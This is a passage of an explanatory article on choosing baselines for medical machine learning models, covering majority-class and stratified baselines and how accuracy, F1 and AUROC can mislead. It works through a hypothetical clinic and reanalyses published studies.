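# Baselines in medical machine learning: how the comparison decides whether a model looks good

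## What a baseline is and why a medical score needs one

Machine learning models in medicine use a patient's records, images or measurements to estimate whether the patient has a disease or will develop one. Researchers summarize a model's performance in a score, such as the share of patients it classifies correctly. A baseline is a simpler predictor, or a simpler policy for treating patients, whose score researchers compare with the model's to see how much the model adds. Some baselines are trivial, such as a constant answer, a random guess or a fixed rule that uses no information about the individual patient. Others are serious alternatives to the model, such as a standard statistical model or the doctors who make the judgment today.

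Suppose a model classifies 89.4% of a clinic's patients correctly. If only 2% of those patients are ill, a program that labels everyone healthy is right 98% of the time, but it finds none of the ill patients, so its high accuracy doesn't make it a good model. To interpret the 89.4%, a reader needs to know how common the disease is, which mistakes make up the other 10.6%, and what a program that uses no patient information would score on the same patients.

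The word "baseline" means different things in medicine and machine learning. The US National Cancer Institute's dictionary of cancer terms defines it as an initial measurement that doctors compare with later ones, such as the size of a tumor before treatment. In Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a baseline is a model used as a reference point for judging another model. A medical paper can use both senses, reporting patients' blood pressure "at baseline" and a model that "beats the baseline".

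### A clinic with 10,000 patients

A hypothetical clinic has 10,000 patients, of whom 200 have the condition of interest. A model flags some of the 10,000 as probably ill. The confusion matrix is a table of four counts, showing how many patients with and without the condition the model flagged and how many it did not.

| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 120 (true positives) | 980 (false positives, or false alarms) | 1,100 |
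| Model does not flag the patient | 80 (false negatives, or missed cases) | 8,820 (true negatives) | 8,900 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Most common measures are calculated directly from these counts. The last column below shows the scores of a coin toss, which on average flags half of the ill people (100) and half of the healthy people (4,900).

| Measure | What it is | The clinic's model | Coin toss |
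|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of patients who have the condition | 200 / 10,000 = 2% | 2% |
| Sensitivity (recall) | share of true cases flagged | 120 / 200 = 60% | 50% |
| Specificity | share of non-cases left unflagged | 8,820 / 9,800 = 90% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | share of flagged patients who have the condition | 120 / 1,100 = 10.9% | 2% |
| Accuracy | share of all patients classified correctly | 8,940 / 10,000 = 89.4% | 50% |
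| Balanced accuracy | average of sensitivity and specificity | (60% + 90%) / 2 = 75% | 50% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of positive predictive value and sensitivity | 240 / (240 + 980 + 80) = 0.185 | 0.038 |

A positive predictive value of 10.9% looks poor on its own, since about nine in ten flagged patients are healthy, but the coin's is only 2%. A patient flagged by the model is therefore more than five times as likely to be ill as the average patient in the clinic. The model's accuracy is 39 points higher than the coin's, yet lower than that of the program that flags nobody. When the outcome is rare, a coin is far too easy a baseline for accuracy, and reporting only that comparison would make the model look much better than it is.

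Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity start from the true outcome, which nobody knows when the model runs. Positive predictive value starts from the flag, which the doctor does have, and it therefore changes with prevalence. If half of the 10,000 patients in a study were ill, the same model would find 3,000 cases and raise 500 false alarms. Its positive predictive value would be 86%, with the same sensitivity and specificity as before.

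That shift happens in practice. According to Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, a guide for radiologists, the studies that companies submit for regulatory approval commonly have a prevalence of about 50%, mainly because a lower one would demand very large samples. Their example is a tool with European and US clearance that looks for unsuspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. It has 94% sensitivity and 95% specificity. In a hospital where 3% of the scans show a clot, its accuracy is 95%, which sounds fine, yet 63% of its flags are false. (A tool that never flagged anything would reach 97%.)

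High sensitivity on its own can be just as uninformative. In *On evaluation metrics for medical applications of artificial intelligence*, Hicks, Strümke and colleagues (2022) re-examined a published system that finds polyps in colonoscopy videos. Its developers reported as their main result a sensitivity of 99.7%, or 337 of 338 polyps. Hicks and colleagues estimated its frame-by-frame precision at 0.33, which means two false alarms for every correct detection. This estimate is rough because they had to assume the length of the videos and how long each polyp stayed in view, but precision that low is compatible with the reported sensitivity.

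F1 combines both problems into one number, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. A harmonic mean stays close to the smaller of its two parts. The ordinary average of 10.9% and 60% is about 35%, while the harmonic mean is 18.5%. A model therefore cannot get a high F1 by flagging everyone or by flagging only the few most obvious cases. However, F1 ignores true negatives and depends on which group the researcher labels "positive". If healthy people at the clinic were labeled "positive" instead, F1 would rise from 0.185 to 0.943 with the same predictions.

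Specialists disagree about whether to use F1. Klontzas and colleagues strongly recommend it over accuracy when fewer than 40% of patients have the disease. Van Calster and colleagues checked whether each of 32 measures gives the correct probabilities the best expected score, and whether it either measures only statistical performance or properly accounts for the consequences of errors. F1 was the only measure to fail both tests. The journal version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), reaches the same conclusion. Both groups distrust accuracy for rare outcomes but disagree about what should replace it. A reader can learn very little from an F1 of 0.185 without the F1 of a baseline on the same patients, with the same labels.

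The remaining measure, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), cannot be calculated from the four counts alone. Most models give each patient a risk, say 7% or 40%, and someone then picks a threshold above which patients are flagged. AUROC does not depend on this threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case gets a higher risk than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

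The clinic has 200 × 9,800 = 1,960,000 such pairs. If its model gave only yes-or-no answers, it would rank 54% of them correctly (the case flagged, the non-case not), 4% the wrong way round, and the other 42% as ties. Counting each tie as half correct gives 0.75, the same as the balanced accuracy. With graded risks the figure would usually be different, because the model could also rank patients within the flagged and unflagged groups.

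Klontzas and colleagues warn that AUROC can be misleadingly high for rare diseases, where true negatives dominate, but Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling it misleading. The second position seems better founded, provided people use AUROC only to judge how well a model ranks patients. In the yes-or-no version of the clinic, AUROC stays at 0.75 whether 2% or 50% of patients are ill, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a ward will have to deal with. It also doesn't show whether the predicted risks are right. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extreme risk would then fall below the threshold for cancer surgery.

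### Which comparisons a medical model should face

A coin toss and a program that flags nobody are only the start. Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit*, drew up 20 questions for people who build, review or rely on medical models. One of them is whether the researchers compared their algorithm with the best current technology and with other appropriate baselines. Vollmer and colleagues ask for three comparisons:

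- **Uninformed guessing**, such as always predicting the most common outcome. This is a sanity check that the model has learned anything.
- **The standard statistical method** for the question. For survival times, that would be a proportional hazards model, which relates patients' characteristics to their rate of death over time.
- **Current practice**, meaning whatever doctors now prefer: a clinical diagnosis, a laboratory test or an existing model.

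Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, compare uninformed guessing to the placebo arm of a drug trial. Researchers often test a new drug against a placebo when no standard therapy exists, and a study of prediction models can likewise include a method that by design does no better than chance. In their example, an outcome affects 5% of patients. Predicting that no patient will have it gives an error rate of only 5%, so they conclude that a useful model must have a lower one.

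The analogy with drug trials is a good one, but the conclusion holds only if the error rate is the right measure. The clinic's model is wrong about 10.6% of patients, compared with 2% for the program that flags nobody, though it finds 120 ill people whom that program misses. Whether the model is the better choice depends on how much harm a missed case does compared with a false alarm. A placebo arm needs real patients and months of follow-up, whereas the score of a constant answer usually takes one line of arithmetic, so leaving it out of a paper is hard to justify.

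A drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than the one already in use. Boulesteix and colleagues observe that new treatments have to be compared with the current standard of care, but that this is much less common in research on statistical methods. The result is what Vollmer and colleagues call "weak comparator" bias, in which a new model looks strong because it was compared with a poorly built model or with none. They cite a systematic review of proposed improvements to the Framingham score, a long-established formula for estimating the risk of a heart attack within ten years. Most of the proposals had flaws in design, analysis or reporting that cast doubt on the claimed gains.

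An honest comparison can show that a complex model does only slightly better than a simple one. Google researchers used deep learning on electronic health records to predict deaths, readmissions and length of stay, and in an appendix they compared it with logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. Vollmer and colleagues put the gain in the area under the curve at 0.01 to 0.02 on each task, which means that deep learning correctly ranked one or two more pairs of patients in every hundred. A hospital would have to weigh that gain against the cost of running a more complex model that is harder to inspect.

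*Machine learning for medical imaging* (Varoquaux and Cheplygina, 2022) describes how researchers can choose the wrong baseline, either by overlooking recent progress or by forgetting a simple method that already works. In one review it cites, convolutional neural networks (the usual deep learning tool for images) were no better at diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans than support vector machines, an older and simpler technique. The paper also recommends comparing models with clinical methods, which may not use images at all, because a model can outperform every other image-reading program and still add nothing to what a doctor learns from talking to the patient.

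A model does not always have to beat the baseline of current practice. Vollmer and colleagues accept that a tool may be worth having at equal or lower accuracy, for example if it needs less data and so works for more patients. They ask researchers to explain why such a tool is justified and to report the difference in accuracy.

### Why the stakes are high in medicine

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government survey, found that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The most common use was predicting the course or risks of inpatients. Of the hospitals with such models, 82% had evaluated accuracy for at least some of them and 71% for all or most. These figures are self-reported, and about half of the invited hospitals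 responded. Many events that hospitals want to predict are rare, and a model that identifies none of the patients who will have a rare event can still pass an accuracy check that lacks a baseline.

Accuracy also counts missed cases and false alarms equally, though they do different amounts of harm. For ADNEX, the usual advice is to operate as if for cancer once the estimated probability reaches 10%. Van Calster and colleagues explain that this means accepting up to nine bigger operations on women with benign tumors for each one on a woman with cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the acceptable threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%, or from 19 unneeded operations per cancer down to 1.5. The invented clinic's model raises about eight false alarms per case found, which only some of those clinicians would accept. Missing a case is usually worse than raising a false alarm, but not always.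 Klontzas and colleagues give the example of suspected brain tumors, where a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy or brain surgery.

The evidence so far suggests that users often can't spot a bad model, so they may not be able to limit the damage it does. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The researchers had invented the suggestions and made 12 of the last 40 wrong, so the drop may be a different size in a real clinic.

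*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI got worse while doctors were using it. The 48 participants, over a third of them final-year medical students, classified 40 heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They had been told that the AI reached 96% accuracy in validation, but its reliability fell from 90% in the first ten recordings to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. The participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% to 58%, not far above a coin toss. Afterwards, 12.5% reported unprompted that the system had got worse, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked about changes.

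Half of the participants had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and those first answers served as a baseline for unassisted performance. The baseline did not decline significantly across the four blocks. Without it, the fall to 58% could have been mistaken for an effect of tiredness.

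## Always predicting the most common outcome

The simplest trivial baseline for a yes-or-no question gives every patient the same answer, whichever one was more common in the training data. Researchers call this the majority-class baseline because "class" is the machine learning term for an outcome category. The program that labels all 10,000 clinic patients healthy is an example.

This baseline's accuracy depends only on prevalence. If a share *p* of patients have the condition, answering "no" for everyone has an accuracy of 1 − *p*, and answering "yes" has an accuracy of *p*. The baseline always predicts the more common outcome, so its accuracy is the larger of the two. In the clinic, *p* is 0.02, so the accuracy is 98%.

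No predictor that ignores information about the patient can be more accurate, on average, than always predicting the most common outcome. If a share *p* of patients have the condition and a program flags a random share *q* of all patients, its expected accuracy is *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*). This is a weighted average of *p* and 1 − *p*, so it never exceeds the larger of the two, which is the baseline's accuracy.

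When most patients are healthy, the baseline predicts that every patient is healthy, so it differs from the model only on the patients the model flags. The model is right about the flagged patients who are ill, and the baseline is right about the rest of those flagged. The model's accuracy minus the baseline's is therefore the number of true positives minus the number of false positives, divided by the total number of patients. For the clinic, that is (120 − 980) / 10,000, or −8.6 percentage points, which matches the difference between the model's accuracy of 89.4% and the baseline's 98%.

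A model therefore beats this baseline on accuracy only if more than half of the patients it flags have the disease. That proportion is hard to reach for a rare disease and often higher than doctors want, as the usual threshold for ADNEX shows.

The opposite constant answer, flagging everyone, is useless for accuracy at the clinic but does better on other measures:

| Measure | Flag nobody | Flag everyone | The clinic's model |
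|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98% | 2% | 89.4% |
| Sensitivity | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Specificity | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | undefined (no flags) | 2% | 10.9% |
| Negative predictive value (share of unflagged patients who are healthy) | 98% | undefined (nobody unflagged) | 99.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| F1 | 0 | 0.039 | 0.185 |

A fair comparison uses whichever constant answer scores best on the chosen measure. At the clinic, that is flagging nobody for accuracy and flagging everyone for F1. Neither sensitivity nor specificity alone can distinguish a good model from a constant answer, because flagging everyone gives 100% sensitivity and flagging nobody gives 100% specificity.

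### Studies that leave it out

*Stronger Baseline Models* (Wolfrath, Wolfrath and colleagues, 2024) re-examined the results of five recent, well-cited medical prediction papers to look for the effect of weak or missing comparison models. Two of the five also show what a reader misses when a paper doesn't report the accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome. The baseline accuracies below are calculated from the share of patients who died.

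One of the two papers is about gastrectomy, the surgical removal of all or part of the stomach. In *Automated machine learning (AutoML) can predict 90-day mortality after gastrectomy for cancer*, SenthilKumar, Madhusudhana and colleagues (2023) used software that trains many models automatically and combines the best of them. Their data covered 39,108 patients in a US cancer registry, of whom 3,473 died within 90 days. Wolfrath and colleagues put the combined model's accuracy at just over 84%. Predicting that every patient survives would be about 91.1% accurate.

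In the original paper, the model had a sensitivity of 43%, a specificity of 89% and a positive predictive value of 28%. If deaths were as common among the 7,712 validation patients as in the whole registry sample, the model correctly flagged about 295 people who died and wrongly flagged about 770 who lived. That difference makes it six points less accurate than predicting survival for every patient. Its negative predictive value of 94% should also be compared with the 91% of all patients who survived.

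Wolfrath and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the same problem and got an accuracy of 81%, which makes the published model look three points better. Both models are well below the 91.2% accuracy of always predicting the most common outcome.

The other paper is *Individual-Level Fatality Prediction of COVID-19 Patients Using AI Methods* (Li, Horowitz and colleagues, 2020). After removing records with missing data, the researchers had 28,958 people with confirmed infections, of whom 530 (1.83%) had died. They trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct its input, on survivors only. If it reconstructed a new patient's data poorly, they took the patient to be unlike the survivors and predicted death. Wolfrath and colleagues give its accuracy as just over 90%, but predicting that everyone survives would be 98.17% accurate.

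When so few patients die, an accuracy eight points below that of always predicting survival implies many false alarms. The autoencoder's sensitivity was between 0.4 and 0.5. With a sensitivity of 0.45 and an accuracy of 90%, it would find about 82 of the 183 deaths in every 10,000 patients and raise about 900 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in twelve would be correct. Li and colleagues warn that accuracy is unreliable on such unbalanced data and that a model can score very high by never predicting the rare event. They still list accuracy among their measures and report it as "above 0.9" for every model, without stating that always predicting survival would score 98.17%.

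Recent work has the same omission. *Knowledge-Augmented Large Language Model for Multimodal Electronic Health Record–Based Risk Prediction* (Datta, Cui and colleagues, June 2026) presents a system called KAMELEON. A language model reads the doctors' notes on an intensive care patient and writes a prediction with an explanation. A second, conventional model then combines this output with laboratory results, vital signs and other records. One task was to predict which patients would be readmitted to the hospital within 30 days. In the test set 3.8% were, so always predicting "not readmitted" would be 96.2% accurate.

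The most accurate of the compared versions, a small neural network, reached 91% accuracy but found 28% of the readmissions. A version built on a balanced random forest (many decision trees, each trained on equal numbers of both outcomes) reached 80% accuracy and found 79% of them. Removing the language model's explanations from the system raised accuracy to 94% but cut the share of readmissions found to 6%. Datta and colleagues rightly describe such gains in accuracy as misleading and attribute them to the dominant class, patients who were not readmitted. Always predicting no readmission would have been 96.2% accurate, which shows the same problem without an experiment.

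A model with high accuracy may barely beat the baseline. In *Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data*, Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues (2020) reviewed attempts to predict premature birth from electrohysterograms, which record the womb's electrical activity through electrodes on the abdomen. In one of the few studies whose testing they considered sound, the model had an accuracy of 0.89 on 138 recordings. Always predicting birth at term would have scored 0.86 on the same recordings. The model made only about four more correct predictions, a difference that chance could explain.

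Five reanalyzed papers are far too few to estimate how often papers leave the figure out, but the conditions for the mistake are common. Across the stroke studies in *Predictive Value of Machine Learning for Poststroke Mortality Risk*, a 2026 meta-analysis, about 11% to 13% of patients died, so predicting survival for everyone would be 87% to 89% accurate. Few of the studies considered the effect of this imbalance, and the models were better at recognizing survivors than deaths.

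### Losing on accuracy and still ranking patients usefully

A model can be useful even if it is less accurate than the majority-class baseline. The gastrectomy model has an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.5 for a constant prediction, and the patients it flagged died about three times as often as the average patient.

The table shows accuracy and AUROC for the models discussed so far. Wolfrath and colleagues fitted the weighted logistic regression to the COVID-19 data, giving each death more weight in training because deaths were rare.

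| Task and predictor | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| **Death after gastrectomy (8.8%)** | | |
| Always "survives" | 91.2% | 0.5 |
| Published combined model | just over 84% | 0.77 |
| **Death from COVID-19 (1.83%)** | | |
| Always "survives" | 98.17% | 0.5 |
| Published autoencoder | just over 90% | about 0.7 |
| Weighted logistic regression | slightly lower than the autoencoder | about 0.83 |
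| **Readmission within 30 days (3.8%)** | | |
| Always "not readmitted" | 96.2% | 0.5 |
| KAMELEON without explanations | 94% | 0.70 |
| KAMELEON, neural network | 91% | 0.82 |
| KAMELEON, balanced random forest | 80% | 0.845 |

For COVID-19 and for readmission, ranking the predictors by accuracy reverses their ranking by AUROC. A researcher who chose the most accurate predictor would choose the one that uses no information about the patients.

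A model can be less accurate than this baseline and still have learned something, because its accuracy depends on the threshold for flagging people. Weighting the rare outcome more heavily, or balancing the training data, makes a model flag more people, and every flag that is more likely wrong than right lowers accuracy. If its users raised the threshold until it flagged nobody, its accuracy would equal the baseline's.

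Woodman's commentary *Machine learning algorithms* (2024) makes this case with a study by Foppiani and colleagues of 734 people with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the level for diabetes). The study tried to predict who would not respond to a year of Mediterranean diet and exercise. Since 499 people did not respond, predicting that nobody would respond was correct 68.0% of the time. Only one of the twelve models, a random forest, did better, at 68.5%.

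The shortcut from the start of this section gives the same result. The forest picked out 126 people as likely responders, of whom 65 responded and 61 did not, so it was right about four more people than if it had always predicted no response. That is a very small gain in accuracy for collecting 59 measurements per person. Yet 52% of the people the forest picked out did respond, compared with 32% of the whole group, and its AUROC was 0.687. Woodman argues that comparing accuracy with the majority class makes a model look worse than it is when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. Someone who is wrongly given the diet loses a year before moving on to other treatment, whereas someone who wrongly misses it may take drugs for life.

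Woodman is right about the measure, but the argument about which mistake is worse also counts against the forest. Offering the diet to all 734 people would reach all 235 responders, while using the forest at this threshold would reach 65. If missing a responder is the worse mistake, the forest has to beat a policy of offering the diet to everyone, and it might do better with a lower threshold.

A good AUROC doesn't prove that a model is useful either. The gastrectomy model missed more than half of the deaths. Two of its three most influential inputs were the length of the hospital stay and the share of examined lymph nodes that contained cancer, neither of which a surgeon knows when deciding whether to operate. SenthilKumar and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.71 and a positive predictive value of 21% without these two inputs.

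### When the baseline scores zero

The majority-class baseline can be hard to beat on accuracy, but it is easy to beat on sensitivity and F1 if the rare outcome counts as "positive". The baseline flags nobody, so it scores zero on both measures, and a model with a single correct alarm scores higher. A paper that offers no other comparison on these measures therefore hasn't meaningfully tested its model on them.

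Flagging everyone is the better comparator for F1. With *N* patients it gives *pN* true positives, (1 − *p*)*N* false positives and no missed cases. F1 is twice the true positives divided by the sum of twice the true positives, the false positives and the missed cases, which comes to

F1 = 2*p* / (2*p* + 1 − *p*) = 2*p* / (1 + *p*).

A model that predicts the positive outcome for every patient has an F1 of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the prevalence. This is 0.039 at the clinic, where the prevalence is 2%, and it rises to 0.33 at a prevalence of 20%, 0.67 at 50% and 0.89 at 80%. An F1 of 0.6 could therefore be excellent or worse than this baseline, depending on how common the positive outcome is.

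Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that no uninformed strategy has a higher expected F1 than flagging everyone. If there are *a* true cases, making up a share *p* of all patients, a program that flags *c* patients at random has an expected F1 of 2*pc* / (*a* + *c*), which rises with every additional patient flagged. At the clinic, flagging 1,100 people at random (as many as the model flags) gives 0.034, flagging half of the patients gives 0.038, and flagging all of them gives 0.039.

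Lipton and colleagues showed that if a model's predicted probabilities are correct, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the best F1 the model can reach. A model with no information beyond the prevalence, *p*, gives every patient the probability *p*, and half of its best F1 is *p* / (1 + *p*). This is below *p*, so a useless model tuned for F1 flags everybody. In a case study on labeling medical articles, they found that a system tuned this way frequently assigned rare labels once it had lost the information needed to predict them. Maximizing F1 also does not account for the consequences of a false alarm, so it is an odd way to set a threshold in medicine.

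In *Machine Learning for Predicting 12-Month Survival after Liver Transplantation*, De Oliveira, Leal and colleagues (June 2026) trained five models on transplants performed in the state of São Paulo and tested them on the 2022 transplants, 20.4% of which ended in death within a year. They compared the models with MELD, a score of liver disease severity used to decide who gets a transplant first. With death as the positive outcome, the models had F1 scores between 0.355 and 0.376, while MELD's precision, recall and F1 were all zero.

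Flagging every patient as likely to die would score about 0.339 by the formula above, so 0.376 looks impressive only when compared with zero. The best model scores slightly above 0.339, and the worst barely above it.

The zero also seems to come from the cutoff rather than a lack of information in MELD. In the same paper's survival analysis, MELD correctly identified 25.5% of the patients who died and 86.3% of those who lived. Those figures imply an F1 for death of about 0.285, which is well above zero but lower than the F1 from predicting death for every patient.

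With survival as the positive outcome, the models' F1 scores run from 0.709 to 0.799 and MELD's is 0.840. Predicting survival for everyone would score 0.886, higher than all of them. These baselines support De Oliveira and colleagues' conclusions that the models' ability to tell patients apart is modest (the best AUROC was 0.599) and that the models are not ready for use in decisions.

The gastrectomy model's sensitivity and positive predictive value give an F1 of about 0.34, lower than that of any transplant model. But deaths were much rarer among the gastrectomy patients, so flagging everyone would score only 0.16. The gastrectomy model's F1 is therefore about twice its baseline, while the transplant models score at most 11% above theirs.

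### Test sets with equal numbers of ill and healthy people

A researcher can also make a model beat the majority-class baseline by changing the mix of patients in the test set. If half of them are ill, the baseline's accuracy is 50%. The clinic's model, still with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, would have 75% accuracy. The same model has gone from 8.6 percentage points behind the baseline to 25 points ahead, and its positive predictive value is now the flattering 86% calculated earlier.

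The clinic's model beats the majority-class baseline on any test set where more than one in seven patients (about 14%) are ill, even though it doesn't beat the baseline at the clinic itself. A test set can therefore make the model look better than the baseline without being fully balanced.

Researchers sometimes have good reason to collect extra cases, as in the approval studies of radiology tools. A reader can then calculate the accuracy at the real prevalence, *p*, as sensitivity × *p* + specificity × (1 − *p*). For the clinic, this gives 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.9 × 0.98, or 89.4%. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same in ordinary patients, which may not be true if the extra cases were unusually obvious.

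Many researchers balance their data with SMOTE, a method that creates synthetic patients by blending the measurements of similar real ones. This is legitimate for training data. But applying SMOTE before setting the test patients aside badly compromises the test, because synthetic cases end up in the test set and the training set contains near-copies of test patients.

Vandewiele and colleagues found 11 studies of premature birth in which they suspected this mistake. All used the same public collection of 300 recordings, 262 from women who gave birth at term and 38 from women who gave birth early. Seven of the studies reported AUROCs between 0.89 and 0.99, and four reported accuracies between 83% and 97%. Always predicting a term birth is 87.25% accurate on the 298 recordings that Vandewiele and colleagues could use, which is higher than the lowest reported accuracy of 83%, though 83% would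 be impressive on balanced data.

They rebuilt all 11 methods, filling in missing details as favorably as they could. They came close to the published results only when they balanced the data before splitting it into training and test sets. When they split first and balanced only the training data, the AUROCs fell to between 0.47 and 0.62, so several methods did no better than chance.

Vandewiele and colleagues showed how strong the effect can be using random data. They generated 10,000 data points with five random values each and labeled a tenth of them positive at random, so there was nothing to learn. A model trained and tested properly had an AUROC of 0.48, but applying SMOTE before the split raised it to 0.95. AUROC doesn't depend on the balance of the test set, so the entire rise comes from near-copies and other leaked information. Accuracy looks better both because of the leak and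 because balancing the test set weakens the baseline.

A reader can sometimes spot the problem from the published numbers. *Prediction of Preterm Deliveries from EHG Signals Using Machine Learning* (Fergus, Cheung and colleagues, 2013), one of the 11 studies, used SMOTE to turn the 38 early births into 262. The sensitivities it reports include 0.8653, 0.9038 and 0.9230, which match 45, 47 and 48 out of 52. This suggests that the test set had 52 early births, a fifth of 262, although only 38 women in the data had given birth early. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) develops this kind of check into a systematic method, which can expose the flaw without rebuilding the models, and applies it to the premature birth studies.

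### When the majority changes between training and testing

The majority-class baseline always predicts the outcome that was more common in its training data. If the other outcome is more common among the test patients, the baseline is wrong for most of them. Suppose researchers train on patients from a specialist hospital, where 60% have the condition, and test at a clinic where 2% do. The baseline predicts "ill" for everyone and is right 2% of the time, which almost any model will beat. It is better to compare the model with whichever constant prediction is most accurate on the test patients, even though nobody could have been sure in advance which one that would be. Here, it is "not ill", which is right 98% of the time.

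The same thing can happen within a single dataset. Researchers with few patients often use leave-one-out testing, in which they train on all patients but one, predict that patient's outcome, and repeat this for every patient. *Bootstrapping the out-of-sample predictions for efficient and accurate cross-validation* gives an example with 50 positive and 50 negative cases. Leaving out a case of either class makes the other class the majority, 50 to 49, so a baseline that predicts the majority class is wrong every time. It scores 0% where it should score 50%, and a model that guessed by coin toss would appear to be 50 points better.

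For accuracy this happens only when the two classes are almost equal in size. At the clinic, leaving out one patient never changes which outcome is more common. Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2025) proved in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* that the problem is more general for AUROC. At the clinic, a baseline that predicts the training data's prevalence as each patient's risk gives an ill patient a risk of 199 in 9,999, because that patient is left out of the training data, and a healthy patient a risk of 200 in 9,999. The difference is tiny, but AUROC depends only on the order of the risks, and every ill patient ranks below every healthy one. The baseline therefore gets an AUROC of 0, when an uninformed prediction should get 0.5.

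The problem also affects real models, to the extent that their predictions stay close to the average of the training data. On random data, where a fair test would give an AUROC of 0.5, Austin and colleagues found an average of 0.23 for a logistic regression and 0.48 for a random forest. Across 49 public datasets, the median AUROC for logistic regression rose from 0.74 to 0.81 once they corrected the problem. The correction made less difference for published clinical models. The AUROC of one that predicts premature birth from vaginal bacteria rose from 0.692 to 0.697.

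The correction is to remove a second patient from the training data in each round, chosen at random from those whose outcome is the opposite of the set-aside patient's. The training data then has the same balance in every round. In the example with 50 positives and 50 negatives, the baseline always trains on 49 of each, and its expected accuracy returns to 50%, whether it breaks the tie at random or always with the same answer.

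## Guessing in proportion to the class frequencies, and scores corrected for chance

A program can also make a stratified guess, which picks each outcome at random with probability equal to its frequency in the training data. If 2% of the training patients had the condition, the program labels each new patient "ill" with 2% probability and "healthy" with 98% probability, regardless of the patient's record.

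scikit-learn's *sklearn.dummy.DummyClassifier*, a tool in a popular Python library for machine learning, produces this guess and four other trivial baselines. A researcher trains it like any other model, but it ignores the patients' data and only counts the outcomes. Under the "stratified" strategy it then draws a random label for each test patient, independently of the others. The table shows what each strategy does at the clinic.

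| Strategy | Label | Predicted risk | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | always "healthy" | 0% | 98% | 0 |
| Prior | always "healthy" | 2% | 98% | 0 |
| Stratified | "ill" for a random 2% | 100% if labeled "ill", otherwise 0% | 96.08% | 0.02 |
| Uniform | coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.038 |
| Constant, set to "ill" | always "ill" | 100% | 2% | 0.039 |

With prevalence *p*, the stratified guess correctly labels a patient "ill" with probability *p* × *p* and correctly labels a patient "healthy" with probability (1 − *p*) × (1 − *p*). Its expected accuracy is therefore *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which at the clinic is 0.0004 + 0.9604, or 96.08%.

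On average the program flags 200 of the 10,000 patients, and 2% of those 200 are ill. That gives 4 true positives, 196 false alarms, 196 missed cases and 9,604 true negatives. Sensitivity and positive predictive value are both 4 / 200, which equals *p*, so their harmonic mean, F1, also equals *p*. In a single run, the number of ill patients flagged typically varies by about two in either direction, which moves F1 between roughly 0.01 and 0.03. The formulas are therefore a better reference than one random draw.

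The formulas assume that the condition is equally common among the training and test patients. If it affects a share *q* of the training patients and *p* of the test patients, expected accuracy is *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), sensitivity is *q*, and positive predictive value is still *p*. A stratified guess trained at the specialist hospital, where 60% of patients are ill, would be 40.4% accurate at the clinic.

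### An easier baseline for accuracy

Because the stratified guess ignores the patient's data, the proof in the previous section applies to it: on average, it is never more accurate than always predicting the most common outcome. If *m* is the share of patients with the more common outcome, the majority-class baseline scores *m* and the stratified guess scores *m*² + (1 − *m*)². The gap between them is

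*m* − *m*² − (1 − *m*)² = (1 − *m*)(2*m* − 1).

With two outcomes, the accuracy gap between always guessing the most common one and the stratified guess is zero only if both are equally common or everyone has the same one. With more outcomes, the stratified guess still can't have the higher expected accuracy. Its expected accuracy is the sum of the squared shares. Replacing one factor in each square with the largest share can't lower this sum, and the result equals the largest share, which is the accuracy of always guessing the most common outcome.

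At the clinic, the majority-class baseline, which flags nobody, is 1.92 percentage points more accurate than the stratified guess. A model with 97% accuracy would fall between the two, so a paper that compares it only with the stratified guess can make it look good even though flagging nobody would be more accurate. The gap is widest when a quarter of patients have the outcome, with the majority-class baseline scoring 75% and the stratified guess 62.5%.

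The choice of baseline can make a large difference to how good a model looks. In *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026) studied 17,018 Brazilian COVID-19 inpatients, 9.5% of whom needed dialysis, and trained a model to predict which patients would need it. The model's accuracy was 91.0%. That is about eight points better than guessing in proportion to the class frequencies, which would score 82.8%, but only half a point better than predicting that nobody needs dialysis, which would score 90.5%.

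Some researchers may have chosen the easier baseline unintentionally, because the stratified guess was scikit-learn's default strategy before version 0.24. The default since then has been "prior", which has the same accuracy as the majority-class baseline.

### When the stratified guess is the right choice

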